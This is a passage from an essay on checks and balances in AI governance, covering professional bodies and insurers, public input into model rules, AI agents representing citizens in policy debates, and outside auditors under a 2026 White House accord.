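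An obvious objection is that an AI system lacks the independence Dahl's pluralism requires, because a company trains it. Counting Claude and Anthropic as two of the four sides could make power look more divided than it is and let Anthropic blame its product.

Parra-Orlandoni and her colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that their claim is about what AI systems do. Law already treats states and companies as actors without assuming they are people, and AI systems already screen job applicants and decide on loans with little human involvement. This is a good reason to track the systems' effects separately, but a weaker reason to rely on the systems as a check, at least while their developers can retrain them.

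### Professional bodies, insurers and buyers

The Cosmos Institute prefers checks that mostly exist already. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use tools its members consider unsafe. A malpractice insurer could charge more to doctors who ignore professional norms, and a hospital's purchasing officer could refuse to buy a system that doesn't meet those norms. No legislature would have to act first, and a lab would have to satisfy many bodies instead of winning over a single regulator.

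The argument draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and water. She found that lasting arrangements were usually run by the people who used the resource and lived with the results. These arrangements also had overlapping ways to catch rule-breakers. Farmers around Valencia, Spain, divide water through local associations and settle disputes in a court that has met every Thursday for at least five centuries. By analogy, oncologists should help govern AI in cancer medicine, because they use it and learn what goes wrong.

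A commenter on the essay objected that Ostrom's farmers wanted both to use the water and to preserve it, whereas taxi drivers asked to judge self-driving cars may call them unsafe to save their own jobs. The institute's general answer is that no single body should have authority over everything. A patient group or an insurer can challenge a profession that blocks a useful tool, although patients may wait years for the dispute to end.

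Insurers have a good reason to judge risks accurately because they lose money when they don't. This incentive works well for common, measurable harms such as a wrong diagnosis, but badly for a catastrophe that has never happened and would bankrupt the insurer anyway.

The institute concedes that no number of such bodies can undo the concentration of frontier AI production in a handful of labs. A hospital can decline to use a model, but the lab can still train it and sell it to someone else. The institute thinks governments need to deal with the security of model weights and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

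### Public input into a model's rules

Labs could also let the public help write the rules their models follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly a thousand Americans to propose and vote on such rules, then trained an experimental model on the results. Anthropic later added a principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. This gave the public a small influence, but Anthropic still chose the question, the participants and which of their ideas to use.

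*Measuring What Matters* sets a useful standard for telling whether public participation influences a company's decisions or is just publicity. A company gets credit for participation under its index only if it records what people proposed, what it decided and why, and an ordinary feedback form doesn't count.

Few people have time to read dozens of technical proposals, so *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that speak for them. The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tried three ways for 746 people to help divide a budget among AI safety priorities. People could join a debate with AI agents, let an agent interview them and debate on their behalf, or give their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part themselves. Being represented by an agent closed 68 per cent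 of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness.

Agents could also examine information that a company or government cannot show to the public, which would help with the secrecy that hampers citizen panels. People would then have to trust an agent's judgement of evidence they could not see.

A larger set of simulations raises a doubt about fairness. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 debates among agents representing invented people, and compared each person's preferred budget with the group's final one. If a person wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent among four priorities and the group chose 25 per cent each, the two budgets would be 80 per cent alike. The final budget was closer to a person's preference when their agent was told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state preferences in numbers,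 when it spoke later, and when it was based on Claude Opus 5.

If people brought their own agents to such a debate, those who could afford a better model or knew how to instruct it would have more influence. Organisers could give everyone the same model, limit the length of messages and change the speaking order. This would remove some of the differences seen in the simulations, but people could still gain influence by telling their agents to cooperate less or to state preferences in numbers. It would also make the model's supplier very important and leave the decision with the company or government that asked for advice.

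### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards.

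Most of the other proposals are weakened because outsiders cannot see what a lab is doing, and an auditor can help with that problem. But under these commitments, as reported, an auditor who finds a danger has no power to stop a release. An auditor's usefulness also depends heavily on the terms of access, as Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment showed.

The companies will also pay the auditors, who may hesitate to offend a valuable client. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from selling it other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, restricting the other services auditors could sell to those companies, and putting the companies' independent directors in charge of hiring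 auditors.

Defenders of the accord can fairly say that voluntary audits are quicker to arrange than a law and will train people whom a future regulator will need. The same reforms could be added later. An AI auditor would be much more useful if a public body set the standards, received the full report and had to approve the auditor's dismissal, because a lab could then no longer fire an auditor for finding a problem.
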